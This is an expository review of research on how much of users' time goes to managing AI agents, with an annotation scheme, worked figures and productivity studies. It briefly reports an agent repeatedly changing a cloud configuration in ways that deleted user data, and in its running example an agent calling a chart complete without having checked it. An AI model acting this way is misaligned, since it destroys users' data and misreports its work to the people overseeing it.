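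All three models chose the intended category out of six in every scenario, while the clinicians chose it in 73.4% of their answers. But the scenarios were adapted from a rating manual and their labels were fixed in advance, which favoured anyone who matched explicit phrases to definitions. The clinicians considered the wider conversation and often said that the text was ambiguous. All seven who saw one scenario interpreted its defensive user as withdrawn. The researcher's "Fine, save that" is also ambiguous, since she may be satisfied or may have given up.

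The clinicians rated the models' proposed replies at 2.99 out of 5 on average. They thought the replies often acknowledged the problem well but then offered solutions too soon, assumed feelings the user hadn't expressed, or sounded scripted. One objected to a chatbot that changed its tone only after the user had called it insincere: "now you're...trying to frantically repair".

This criticism applies only partly to a session about rents. In therapy, the relationship is part of the treatment, so a therapist has good reason to explore a complaint before offering a solution. The housing researcher wants a chart that includes Eastgate. The agent acknowledged her complaint three times but did not solve the problem. An agent that treats her complaint mainly as a sign of a damaged relationship may prolong the talk that is annoying her.

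### When it is worth discussing the agent

Discussing an agent's conduct sometimes improves what the agent does next, for instance by leading to a clear limit on its actions. In one case from Tang and colleagues' study, an agent repeatedly changed a cloud configuration in ways that deleted, or would have deleted, a store of user accounts. The developer said that data had already been lost and swore at the agent, which then wrote that it needed to stop touching that configuration. The developer also told it to make no more changes and only plan a safe recovery.

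Such talk can also lead to a rule that prevents the same fault later. The checklist in the exchange probably won't prevent it, because it consists mostly of reminders to be careful. A rule such as "Keep rows with blank cells, and tell me how many rows you leave out" would protect Eastgate and the next district with incomplete records.

Sometimes the problem is with the rule itself. A developer quoted in *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked an assistant, "Why aren't you following @user-preferences.mdc right now?" The assistant may be unable to explain why it ignored an instruction. But if the question prompts someone to check whether the file was in the context, the check could reveal a fault that more corrections would not fix. Giampieri's agents, for example, never opened the skills available to them.

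A question about the agent's conduct can also uncover something the user needs to know. The fifth message produced the most useful answer in the exchange, that the agent had never looked at the chart it called complete. Such a question could also reveal a deleted file, an email sent to the wrong person or a test that the agent never ran. Once the researcher knew that nobody had checked the chart, the useful next step was to check it, because she could learn nothing more about it from another apology.

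### How often it happens

No study seems to have directly counted talk about the agent itself. Researchers usually sort messages by what the user wants done, and "Why do you keep doing this?" doesn't clearly ask for anything. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), for example, sorts follow-up messages by whether they extend the previous task, retry or revise it, ask for a variant, or make a new request. None of the four categories fits a question about the assistant.

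*Programming by Chat* comes closer. Tang and colleagues used a model to label 74,998 messages from developers to assistants built into code editors. None of the 20 categories is specifically for talk about the assistant's conduct. Messages that redirect an assistant after its output missed the user's intent make up 7.2% of the total, and the question about the preferences file is one of them. Another 6.1% set the assistant's role or how much it may do by itself, and 2.1% express a feeling or social attitude, such as frustration, thanks or a greeting. Any of these groups could include talk about the assistant's conduct, but they could also include many messages that are only about the task.

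*How2Everything* (2026) reports that a category called "Asking About the Model" covers 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations, and 1.1% of those in WildChat and 4.7% of those in LMSYS-Chat, two public collections. These figures are only a rough guide to how often a session becomes a discussion of the agent, because the category presumably includes people who just ask a chatbot which version it is. It also describes whole conversations, so a long programming session with three turns about the agent's mistakes would probably count as programming.

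In Potts and Sudhof's data, users visibly reacted to at least one failure in about 13% of 100,000 conversations. That is a rough upper limit on the share of those conversations in which noticing a failure led the user to discuss the AI itself. The limit doesn't carry over to agents, because 63% of the conversations had only one user message. Agent sessions offer many more opportunities for such discussion, given that users in SWE-chat pushed back in nearly half of their turns. Neither figure separates complaints about the work ("Eastgate is gone again") from questions about the agent ("Why do you keep doing this?"). A direct count would have to label the two separately, even within one message.

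## Measuring how much of a session goes to managing the agent

To measure how much time goes to managing an agent, someone has to divide a session into activities, label each one and add up the time. Researchers tried this before today's agents existed, with programmers who used an early version of GitHub Copilot.

### Programmers who labelled their own sessions

In 2022, when a programmer paused while typing, Copilot suggested a completion in grey. The programmer could accept it with one key or reject it by typing something else. The software logged these actions but not what people did between them, such as reading the suggestion or thinking about something else.

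In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) therefore had 21 programmers label their own sessions. Each worked on a coding task for about 20 minutes at most while software recorded the screen. Right afterwards, while they still remembered their thinking, they watched the recording and gave each segment one of 12 labels, such as writing new code, crafting a prompt or verifying a suggestion. A segment ran from one logged event to the next. If the programmer had typed during it, a typing label took priority. Otherwise they chose the activity that had taken up most of the segment. They could also answer "I don't know", and did so for 6.5% of the session time, mostly because the video was unclear.

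Checking Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Activities that existed only because of Copilot added up to 51.5%, and every participant spent more than 21% of their session on them.

Programmers did much of their checking after accepting a suggestion, so measuring only the time before acceptance undercounts it. For suggestions that programmers accepted intending to check later, the average checking time rose from about 3 seconds to about 15 when Mozannar and colleagues included what happened after acceptance.

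Nobody in the study did the tasks without Copilot, so the 51.5% doesn't show whether Copilot saved time. Because each person labelled only their own sessions, people may have used the labels differently from one another.

Later studies have applied the idea to chat assistants and agents, mostly with observers labelling the sessions. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organization METR had people sort 143 hours of screen recordings into 27 categories, accurate to about ten seconds. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) reports minutes instead of shares of the session. In sessions of about an hour, participants spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses and 7.5 minutes on prompts, of which 1.6 went to preparation such as choosing a model and selecting context.

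The closest successor that studies agents is *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026). The researchers recorded ten experienced developers working with Copilot's agent on an unfamiliar program for up to two and a quarter hours, and assigned every moment to one of 14 activities. One developer spent 11.7% of the time watching the agent work, and another spent 39.6%.

### Seven labels

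None of these lists of activities has a category for talk about the agent's conduct. A scheme with such a category needs seven labels, which apply to stretches of the user's time.

| Label | What the user is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task work | Working on the result or deciding what it should be | Choosing medians over averages |
| Briefing | Giving the agent background, limits or instructions before it acts | Saying which column holds the rents |
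| Waiting | Staying with the session while the agent works | Looking at a progress message |
| Checking | Approving actions, following the agent's steps or examining the result | Comparing a chart with the table |
| Correcting | Saying what is wrong with the result, or fixing it by hand | "Eastgate is missing" |
| Self-referential talk | Writing or reading about the agent's conduct, reasoning or reliability | "Did you even look at it?" |
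| Equipping the agent | Preparing rules, notes or tools for later use | Saving a checklist |

Everything except task work is meta-work. An activity counts as task work rather than briefing if the user would also have had to do it when working alone. The housing researcher's choice between medians and averages was task work because she would have had to make it anyway. Explaining which column held the rents was briefing because she did it only for the agent.

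Some checking would count as task work under the same test, since careful people also check charts they make themselves. But an observer can't tell how much checking she would have done anyway, so the scheme counts all of it as meta-work and somewhat overstates the meta-work share.

Waiting needs a rule because researchers define it differently. METR's labellers applied the label whenever a developer was waiting for the AI to generate something, while Park and colleagues applied it only when the developer left the agent to work for a while without intervening. Waiting can also look like checking. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts, and a recording may not show whether someone is following closely or just staring at the screen. Here, time while the agent works counts as checking if the user is evidently reading its steps,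 as other work if she turns to other work, and otherwise as waiting.

A turn usually contains several of these activities, so the scheme also needs rules for mixed turns:

1. Split the turn wherever the user's activity changes, and label each part. Parts shorter than half a minute join the stretch next to them.
2. If two activities can't be timed separately, use the label of the one that took longer.
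3. When counting turns, label each turn by the user's message. If the message does two things, choose the one with more words and record the other as a flag.
4. Mark a stretch "unclear" if the evidence doesn't settle it, and report how much time that covers.

Under the third rule, "Eastgate is gone again. Why do you keep doing this?" counts as self-referential talk and also gets a flag for correcting the agent. Flags keep information that a single label would lose. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026) gives each of 317 user turns from one project a main intent and any number of flags. Fixes were the most common main intent, at 33.8% of turns, but only 18.0% of turns were flagged as correcting the agent. Counting every fix as a correction would have overstated how often the user corrected the agent.

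### The measures

Once the labels are in place, the share of meta-work is

share = *M*/(*M* + *W*)

where *M* is the amount of meta-work and *W* the amount of task work. The amounts can be in turns, tokens or minutes of the user's time. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. The token count covers what the user and agent write, and each turn's tokens take the label of the turn. It leaves out files and tool output, because one large file could swamp everything else.

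A second measure is the length of a stall. Call a turn a management turn if its label is anything other than task work. If *s* is the number of the first management turn and *r* is the number of the turn in which the task next moves, the stall lasts

*r* − *s* + 1 turns.

The task moves forward when the result changes in a way the user asked for. If that never happens, the stall counts as lasting at least the number of turns that remained. In the housing researcher's first session, she asked why the agent had renamed the columns and never got her chart, so her stall lasted at least three turns.

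The third measure is the net time saved:

*N* = *A* − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₇)

*A* is how long the user would have needed alone to get an equally good result, and each *t* is the time she spent on one of the seven activities. Timing starts when she begins working on her first message and stops when she accepts the result or gives up, which may be some time after the agent has finished.

### The Eastgate session in numbers

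The exchange about the missing district can serve as an example, with invented figures and a better ending. After the seventh message, the researcher opens the chart and writes, "Eastgate is still missing. Find the step that removes it." The agent finds and removes the line in its script that deletes rows with blank cells, then redraws the chart. She checks every district against the table and accepts the result.

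| Turn | Label of the turn | Tokens | The user's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task work | 6,000 | Task work 3, briefing 2, waiting 2, checking 3 |
| 2 | Correcting | 600 | Correcting 1, waiting 1, checking 1 |
| 3 | Task work | 1,000 | Task work 1, waiting 1, checking 2 |
| 4 | Self-referential talk | 250 | Self-referential talk 3 |
| 5 | Self-referential talk | 300 | Self-referential talk 4 |
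| 6 | Self-referential talk | 500 | Self-referential talk 4 |
| 7 | Equipping the agent | 350 | Equipping 2, checking 2 |
| 8 | Correcting | 1,000 | Correcting 1, waiting 2, checking 5 |

Adding these up by label gives three very different pictures of the same session.

| Label | Turns | Tokens | The user's minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task work | 2 | 7,000 | 4 |
| Briefing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 6 |
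| Checking | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Correcting | 2 | 1,600 | 2 |
| Self-referential talk | 3 | 1,050 | 11 |
| Equipping the agent | 1 | 350 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 10,000 | 40 |
| **Share of meta-work** | **75%** | **30%** | **90%** |

Meta-work makes up a small share of the tokens because the agent wrote a long script in the first turn. Its share is highest when measured in minutes because the researcher spent 13 minutes checking, though she never asked the agent to check anything. Self-referential talk accounts for three of the eight turns and over a quarter of her time, but only about a tenth of the text.

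The first stall lasted one turn, because the agent put Eastgate back as soon as she complained. The second lasted five turns, from turn 4 to turn 8, and took 23 of her 40 minutes. The measure counts the first repair as ending a stall, even though the next run of the script undid it. Counting until Eastgate was back for good would give a single stall of seven turns.

Suppose the researcher would have needed an hour to make the chart alone. Using the agent took her 40 minutes, 90% of which was meta-work, so she saved 20 minutes. If the agent had drawn the right chart in the first turn, she would have spent 10 minutes, 70% of which was meta-work, and saved 50. Making the chart by hand would have involved no meta-work and saved no time. A capable agent takes over most of the task work, so nearly everything left for the user is meta-work. The meta-work share is therefore useful for seeing where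 her time went, but judging whether the agent was worth using requires the net time saved.

### Why the user's minutes matter most

Counting turns gives "Fine, save that" the same weight as a message that took ten minutes to write. It also doesn't measure how much the agent does in each turn. In the process-modelling project, the agent took about 28 actions for every user turn.

Tokens mostly measure the agent's work, which takes none of the user's time until she reads it, and the user's attention is usually the scarcer resource. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, agents' working hours in interactive sessions at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents still spent more time waiting for people than working.

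The time a user spends working also differs from the time the whole job takes. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), agents reduced users' effort but didn't necessarily finish the job sooner. A user who can do something else in the meantime may not mind the wait, but someone with a deadline in an hour probably will.

Some measures relate effort to output. Baumann and colleagues, for example, calculate the user effort and time spent per committed line of code. This helps compare similar programming sessions, but it doesn't apply to a rent chart, and it makes a long solution look better than a short one that does the same job. The benchmark *SWE-Together* (2026) uses a method closer to counting turns: it counts the user's corrections and gives smaller nudges a fifth of the weight.

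Minutes are an imperfect measure of the burden of managing an agent too, because a minute of hard checking counts the same as a minute of idle waiting. They are also hard to assign when sessions overlap. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Assigning each minute only to the session that has the user's attention avoids counting it more than once.

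### Checking the labels

If two people label the same session independently, their agreement shows how clear the categories are. The plain percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two people will agree fairly often by chance, especially when a label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each person had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

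Suppose two annotators decide whether each of 100 turns is self-referential talk. Each says yes to 10 turns, but only five of these are the same. Both say no to 85 turns, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say yes to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the turns and no to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The annotators agree on 90% of all turns, but on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them marked as self-referential.

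It helps to calculate kappa for each label against all the others, as well as for the whole scheme. To check agreement on how many minutes each activity took, the annotators can compare their labels for every ten seconds of a recording. This gives long stretches more weight and reveals disagreements about where one activity ends and the next begins.

Qiao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two annotators. Two researchers each labelled the same 20% of the video, reached an alpha of 0.80, and then split the rest. METR instead checked one in ten of its labellers' submissions against its own labels and paid a bonus for accuracy.

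Models can label far more text than people can. Qiao and colleagues had three models from different companies label 380 prompts separately, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. They then examined 179 disputed decisions, rewrote the definitions and had the models start again. Agreement between the models, measured by alpha, ended above 0.80 for every label. They note that the scheme still needs testing on new data, because they refined the definitions on the same prompts. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, because all three models could misread sarcasm in the same way.

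A better test is to have people label turns that weren't used to write the model's instructions, without seeing the model's labels, and then compare the two sets. Baumann and colleagues compared a small sample of their model's labels with people's, but Shao and colleagues couldn't do this for the Claude.ai conversations.

The comparison can also correct the totals. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 turns as self-referential talk. A person reviews 30 of these and finds 24 correct, which suggests that about 80 of the 100 are. The person then reviews 30 of the other 900 and finds one that the model missed, which suggests about 30 missed turns overall. The corrected total is 110. If the person had found two missed turns, the corrected total would have been 140, so a rare label needs a much larger sample than 30. *Soei* (2026), an analysis of one developer's sessions with Copilot's agent, makes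 this kind of correction with four blind samples of 30 and reports the remaining uncertainty.

### What transcripts leave out

Most large studies have only transcripts, which contain what the user and agent wrote but not the reading and thinking in between. A transcript with timestamps would show that a few minutes passed between the first Eastgate chart and the complaint, but not whether the researcher spent them comparing the chart with the table or doing something unrelated.

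Long gaps are even harder to account for. *Soei* found 195 occasions when the developer returned after more than 30 minutes of inactivity, with a median gap of two and a half hours. If these gaps counted as session time, they would far outweigh everything else. Leaving them out would miss any manual testing the developer did in the meantime, which the log doesn't record.

Screen recordings capture more, but they don't show what someone is thinking. Qiao and colleagues point out that a person can leave a file open while looking elsewhere, or read it without moving the mouse. Recordings can therefore overstate the work of watching the agent and understate the work of reading. METR's labelled recordings may also be unrepresentative, because the labellers started with the shorter ones and many developers did not record the small changes they made after a review.

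Some of the work falls to people outside the session. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A measure of the time a team spends should therefore include colleagues' time, which can rise even when the developer's own time falls.

A user measuring their own sessions can avoid the worst of these gaps by recording the screen, labelling the recording on the same day and noting any work done elsewhere. A colleague can label part of the recording as a check, but will have to guess what the user was thinking. Starting the recording before writing the first message captures preparation time too.

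### When a low figure means little scrutiny

Suppose the researcher had believed the agent at the end of turn 3, when it told her that the chart was complete. She would have spent 15 minutes on the session, 11 of them on meta-work, so the share would have fallen from 90% to 73% and the net time saved would have risen from 20 minutes to 45. She would also have published a chart without the Eastgate district. The 45 minutes don't strictly count, because *A* is the time needed for an equally good result, but nobody would know to correct the figure unless they noticed the omission.

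Qiao and colleagues observed one developer whose code passed 112 of 136 tests, more than most of the group. Asked afterwards to explain the solution, the developer said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This developer asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of prompts but rarely reviewed the output. Across the ten developers, the groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves. The scheme should therefore record who did the checking and flag checks that the user left to the agent.

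Spending a lot of time on checking doesn't guarantee that people will find the faults either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) coded 216 messages from people who supervised an agent on tasks that included defects with no visible symptoms. In one task, the agent's code handled refunds wrongly. Rerunning the provided example or asking the agent to review its code would not necessarily have exposed the fault, but a measure of checking time would include both. Participants had to think of a case that would reveal the fault, and some who saw the revealing evidence still didn't get it fixed.

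Figures on time therefore need to be paired with a separate measure of the result. In an experiment, researchers can plant faults and count how many of them people find. In ordinary use, someone can check a sample of accepted results for errors that the user missed. For the rent chart, this would mean comparing the districts in the chart with those in the table.

Comparing the time spent reading with the amount of text is an easier but rougher way to spot a problem. At 250 words a minute, the 10,000 tokens in the Eastgate session would take about 30 minutes to read. The researcher couldn't have read all of it closely in the time she spent, but she had no reason to, since most of it was a script and she could judge the chart by looking at it. The same figures would have been more worrying if the script itself had been the result.

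### The time the task would have taken

The net time depends on *A*, which is unknown because the researcher didn't make the chart alone. If she would have needed 30 minutes rather than an hour, using the agent added 10 minutes instead of saving 20. She can't measure *A* by making the chart now, because she already knows how it should look and which district causes trouble.

The easiest solution is to ask the user. For *Atria Dawn* (2026), people developing an AI system estimated how long their part of each task would have taken without AI, assuming the same scope and quality. They rated some tasks as infeasible without AI. *A* has no finite value for those tasks, so it makes little sense to talk about time saved. The same goes for time saved on a chart that the researcher would never have bothered to make by hand, because the AI gave her an extra chart without freeing any of her time.

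Such estimates can also be badly wrong. In METR's experiment, developers misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. A model can also estimate the time from the transcript, as Claude did in an Anthropic study covered in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). This works for any number of sessions, but the transcript doesn't show the model how familiar the user is with the work, and many failed attempts may make an easy job look hard.

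Random assignment gives a real comparison. METR's developers listed tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for it, which produced 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The effect of AI is

*S* = (average time with AI)/(average time without AI) − 1

so −50% would mean that tasks took half as long with AI. The forecasts let the researchers adjust for differences in difficulty, since developers had made them before knowing which group a task would be in. The method gives an average effect over many tasks, but it can't supply *A* for any particular session.

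This kind of experiment has become harder to run. METR began a second one in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones who gain most from AI, so their absence probably makes it look less useful than it is. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part, and the time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

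When *A* is unknown, the user can still calculate the break-even point, which is the total time she spent. The Eastgate session saved time if the researcher would have needed more than 40 minutes to make the chart alone. She doesn't need an exact estimate, because the agent saved her time whether the chart would have taken 50 minutes or 90. If her guess is between 30 and 50 minutes, she can't tell whether the agent saved her time.

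## Whether managing the agent costs more than it saves

Managing an agent is worth the effort if doing the job alone would have taken the user longer. Few studies compare the two directly. Most of the evidence comes from one series of experiments with programmers, one AI company's records of its own staff, and surveys of how demanding people find the work.

### From a slowdown to a probable speed-up

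METR's trial from the first half of 2025 is the best-known evidence that using AI can take more time than it saves. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own large open-source projects, and METR allowed AI on a random selection of the tasks. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

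In METR's screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%. If the recordings were typical, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and these two activities took about 15 of those minutes. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the reviewing was spent on suggestions they didn't use. They were also hard to help, because they had worked on their projects for years and already knew most of what an assistant could have looked up for them.

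That result is now history, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's agents. METR began its second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) compares the results with those of the first trial:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
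| Ten of the same developers, later experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the raw results don't establish a speed-up. But Becker and colleagues think the true gain was probably larger, partly because some developers refused to take part. Also, 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but would have taken 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed some of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time.

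How much time AI saved is less clear. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about the size of the change since early 2025. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) concluded that newer models bring "material acceleration". The two statements are compatible because the second is about the direction of the effect, not its size.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore be better at telling which tasks suit AI than at judging how much time it saves them. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, but the best result out of 57 is probably partly due to luck.

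METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, PhD students and managers. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. According to the investment site Angels Den, the median answer was three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value. The two can differ because AI changes which jobs people take on. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard saves a lot of time over building it by hand, but without AI they might have made a plain chart instead. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's first trial had shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

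METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had the same task of making a model-training script run faster.

 

METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time, which excluded any waits they spent on other things. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast on this task. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saved compared with working alone. The difference between the two models does show how quickly such estimates go out of date.

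### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic, whose staff use agents for much of their work. They combined the company's employment and usage records with measures of output, calendars, internal messages, a staff survey and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic published the study, supplied the data and sells the agents. It released only totals and charts, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

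The researchers measured meta-work, in their narrower sense, by using an automatic classifier to sort 2,000 chats into those about the actual work and those about running agents, based on a one-line summary of each chat. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, meta-work meant writing skills for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting ways of working.

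By this definition, meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article on the study, most of the increase came from managing agents, such as writing specifications for groups of agents and having them review each other's work. The infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%.

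These are shares of sessions, not of working time. If a developer spends an hour correcting an agent's attempts to fix a bug, the session counts as ordinary work because it is about the bug. The 22% leaves out the briefing, checking and correcting done in ordinary sessions, so the full burden of managing agents was probably greater than it suggests. But some of this meta-work may save more time than it takes. An employee who spends an afternoon writing a skill may spare dozens of colleagues from having to give the agent the same briefing.

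Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) cites the April 2026 staff survey, which asked employees an open question about how AI had changed their daily work. A fifth of the answers described a shift from doing the work to "managing Claudes".

Output per person rose sharply over the same period. Each engineer made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025, and output also rose in sales, legal work and invoice processing. But the company had tripled in size within a year and its revenue had surged, so salespeople might have closed more deals even without agents.

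To separate the effect of agents from this growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They tracked each person's output over time and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Commits rose significantly after adoption. They also compared code each person wrote by hand with code that person wrote with an agent in the same month and folder. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates.

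This method accounts for some engineers always being more productive than others, but not for an engineer who starts using agents in the same month as she moves to a project that needs a lot of new code. Commits are also a poor measure of value, because an agent may split one change into several, and the researchers warn that more code isn't necessarily better code. The fivefold increase therefore doesn't mean engineers did five times as much useful work. But agents could have made them less productive only if a great deal of the extra code were worthless, and the deletion rates don't suggest that it was.

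METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examines how much AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic. Readers can check little of it, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Why a waiting agent is not a waiting person

Agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Anthropic's interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, comes from an employee's description of the job.

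The 80% figure shows that the agents could have done more if people had directed them faster. It doesn't measure how much time people lost, because a waiting agent delays people only when someone needs its result. Suppose an engineer has five sessions open for an hour, and each agent works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. The agents wait 80% of the time whether she spends the hour moving between them without a break or spends most of it in a meeting and doesn't need the results until the afternoon. If she instead watched one agent work for the whole hour, it would never wait, but she would get nothing else done.

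The ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour also needs careful interpretation. The study assumes a 40-hour week for each employee, adds together the hours of agents that work at the same time, and leaves out waits longer than 30 minutes. If shorter waits count as agent hours, some of those six hours were spent waiting.

Hochstein reads the study from the perspective of cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s, when computers were taking over the control of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that automation gives people different work instead of simply giving them less. He points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The scarce resource is human attention, and he illustrates this with the study's estimates of how long it would take one person to read a week's output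 from their agents:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so these figures mean engineers can't stay in control by reading everything an agent writes. The figures don't measure the actual burden, because nobody needs to read everything.

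Hochstein's other criticism is that agents are poor at showing how urgent their requests are. One engineer in the study compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to a paper on making automation a "team player", in which Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argue that an agent needs some model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without one, the agent leaves the person to sort its requests by importance, which is coordination overhead. Hochstein is commenting on other people's data, and he doesn't claim that the overhead exceeds the gain.

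People at Anthropic also spend more time coordinating with each other. The median employee's time in meetings rose by 20% in a year, and by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. The researchers suspect that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion. The company's growth is probably another cause, since under Brooks's formula, tripling the number of people creates about nine times as many possible communication channels.

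### Surveys of "brain fry" and "botsitting"

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about the strain of using it. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that workers whose AI use needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort, felt 12% more mental fatigue and had 19% more information overload. Among respondents who used AI, 14% had experienced "AI brain fry", which BCG defines as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity. The share was 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments. One engineering manager complained of working harder "to manage the tools than to actually solve the problem".

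People with brain fry also reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. The survey can't show that overseeing AI caused any of this. People in demanding jobs may have more AI output to oversee and also be tired for other reasons, and someone who is already exhausted may find the same oversight harder. The error figures also rely on people's memory. But in the same survey, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower.

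Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that self-rated productivity was highest among respondents who used three AI tools and fell sharply among those who used four or more. This is weak evidence for a limit on the number of agents, because a person who runs ten agents in one program is using only one tool. People may also try many tools because none of them works well.

Strain doesn't rule out saving time. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, half reported both a lighter workload and highly demanding supervision. People may also fill the time they save with more work. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology firm, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that AI increased employees' workloads and blurred the line between work and free time, and concluded that this led to burnout and made the firm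 less efficient in the long run. The firm may not be typical, but the study shows how AI could speed up each task and still lengthen the workday.

Several surveys cover the time people spend looking after AI, which some call "botsitting". Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, describes workers who deliver faster with AI but then have to fix its mistakes. A widely repeated estimate is that botsitting takes 6.4 hours a week, or 16% of a 40-hour week.

 

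That number alone isn't enough to judge whether AI is worth using, because there is no matching figure for the hours AI saved. The number also depends on who answered and what they counted as botsitting.

Glean, which sells workplace AI software, found that people who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their time botsitting, compared with 33% for those who said they got little out of it. Careful supervision may produce better results, or people who get good results may use AI for more ambitious work that needs more supervision. Both groups rated their own results, and Glean has an interest in showing that AI benefits people who use it well.

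### When faster work has to wait for other people

A developer can save time without the firm gaining much. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using data on 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of that gain showed up in the firms' software output. With agents, slower code reviews were the bottleneck.

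If reviewers are the bottleneck, even faster coding helps little until the firm changes who reviews what. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, fits this explanation. According to the interviewees, companies often got the most out of AI when they changed people's roles and the way the workplace was organized to suit it. In Strauss's terms, this reorganizing is part of the wider articulation process, and it takes planning and meetings that no measurement of a single session would include. The companies were all Anthropic's customers, so the interviews probably missed firms that had tried Claude and given up on it.

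Julie Bedard, one of the BCG researchers, told Rogelberg that too many companies add AI to people's existing duties when they should be redesigning the roles.

### How the kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | What it measures | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trials with and without AI | Time per task | Old models in the first; missing developers and tasks in the second |
| Anthropic's staff records | Output before and after adopting agents | Engineers chose when to adopt; commits are a poor measure of value |
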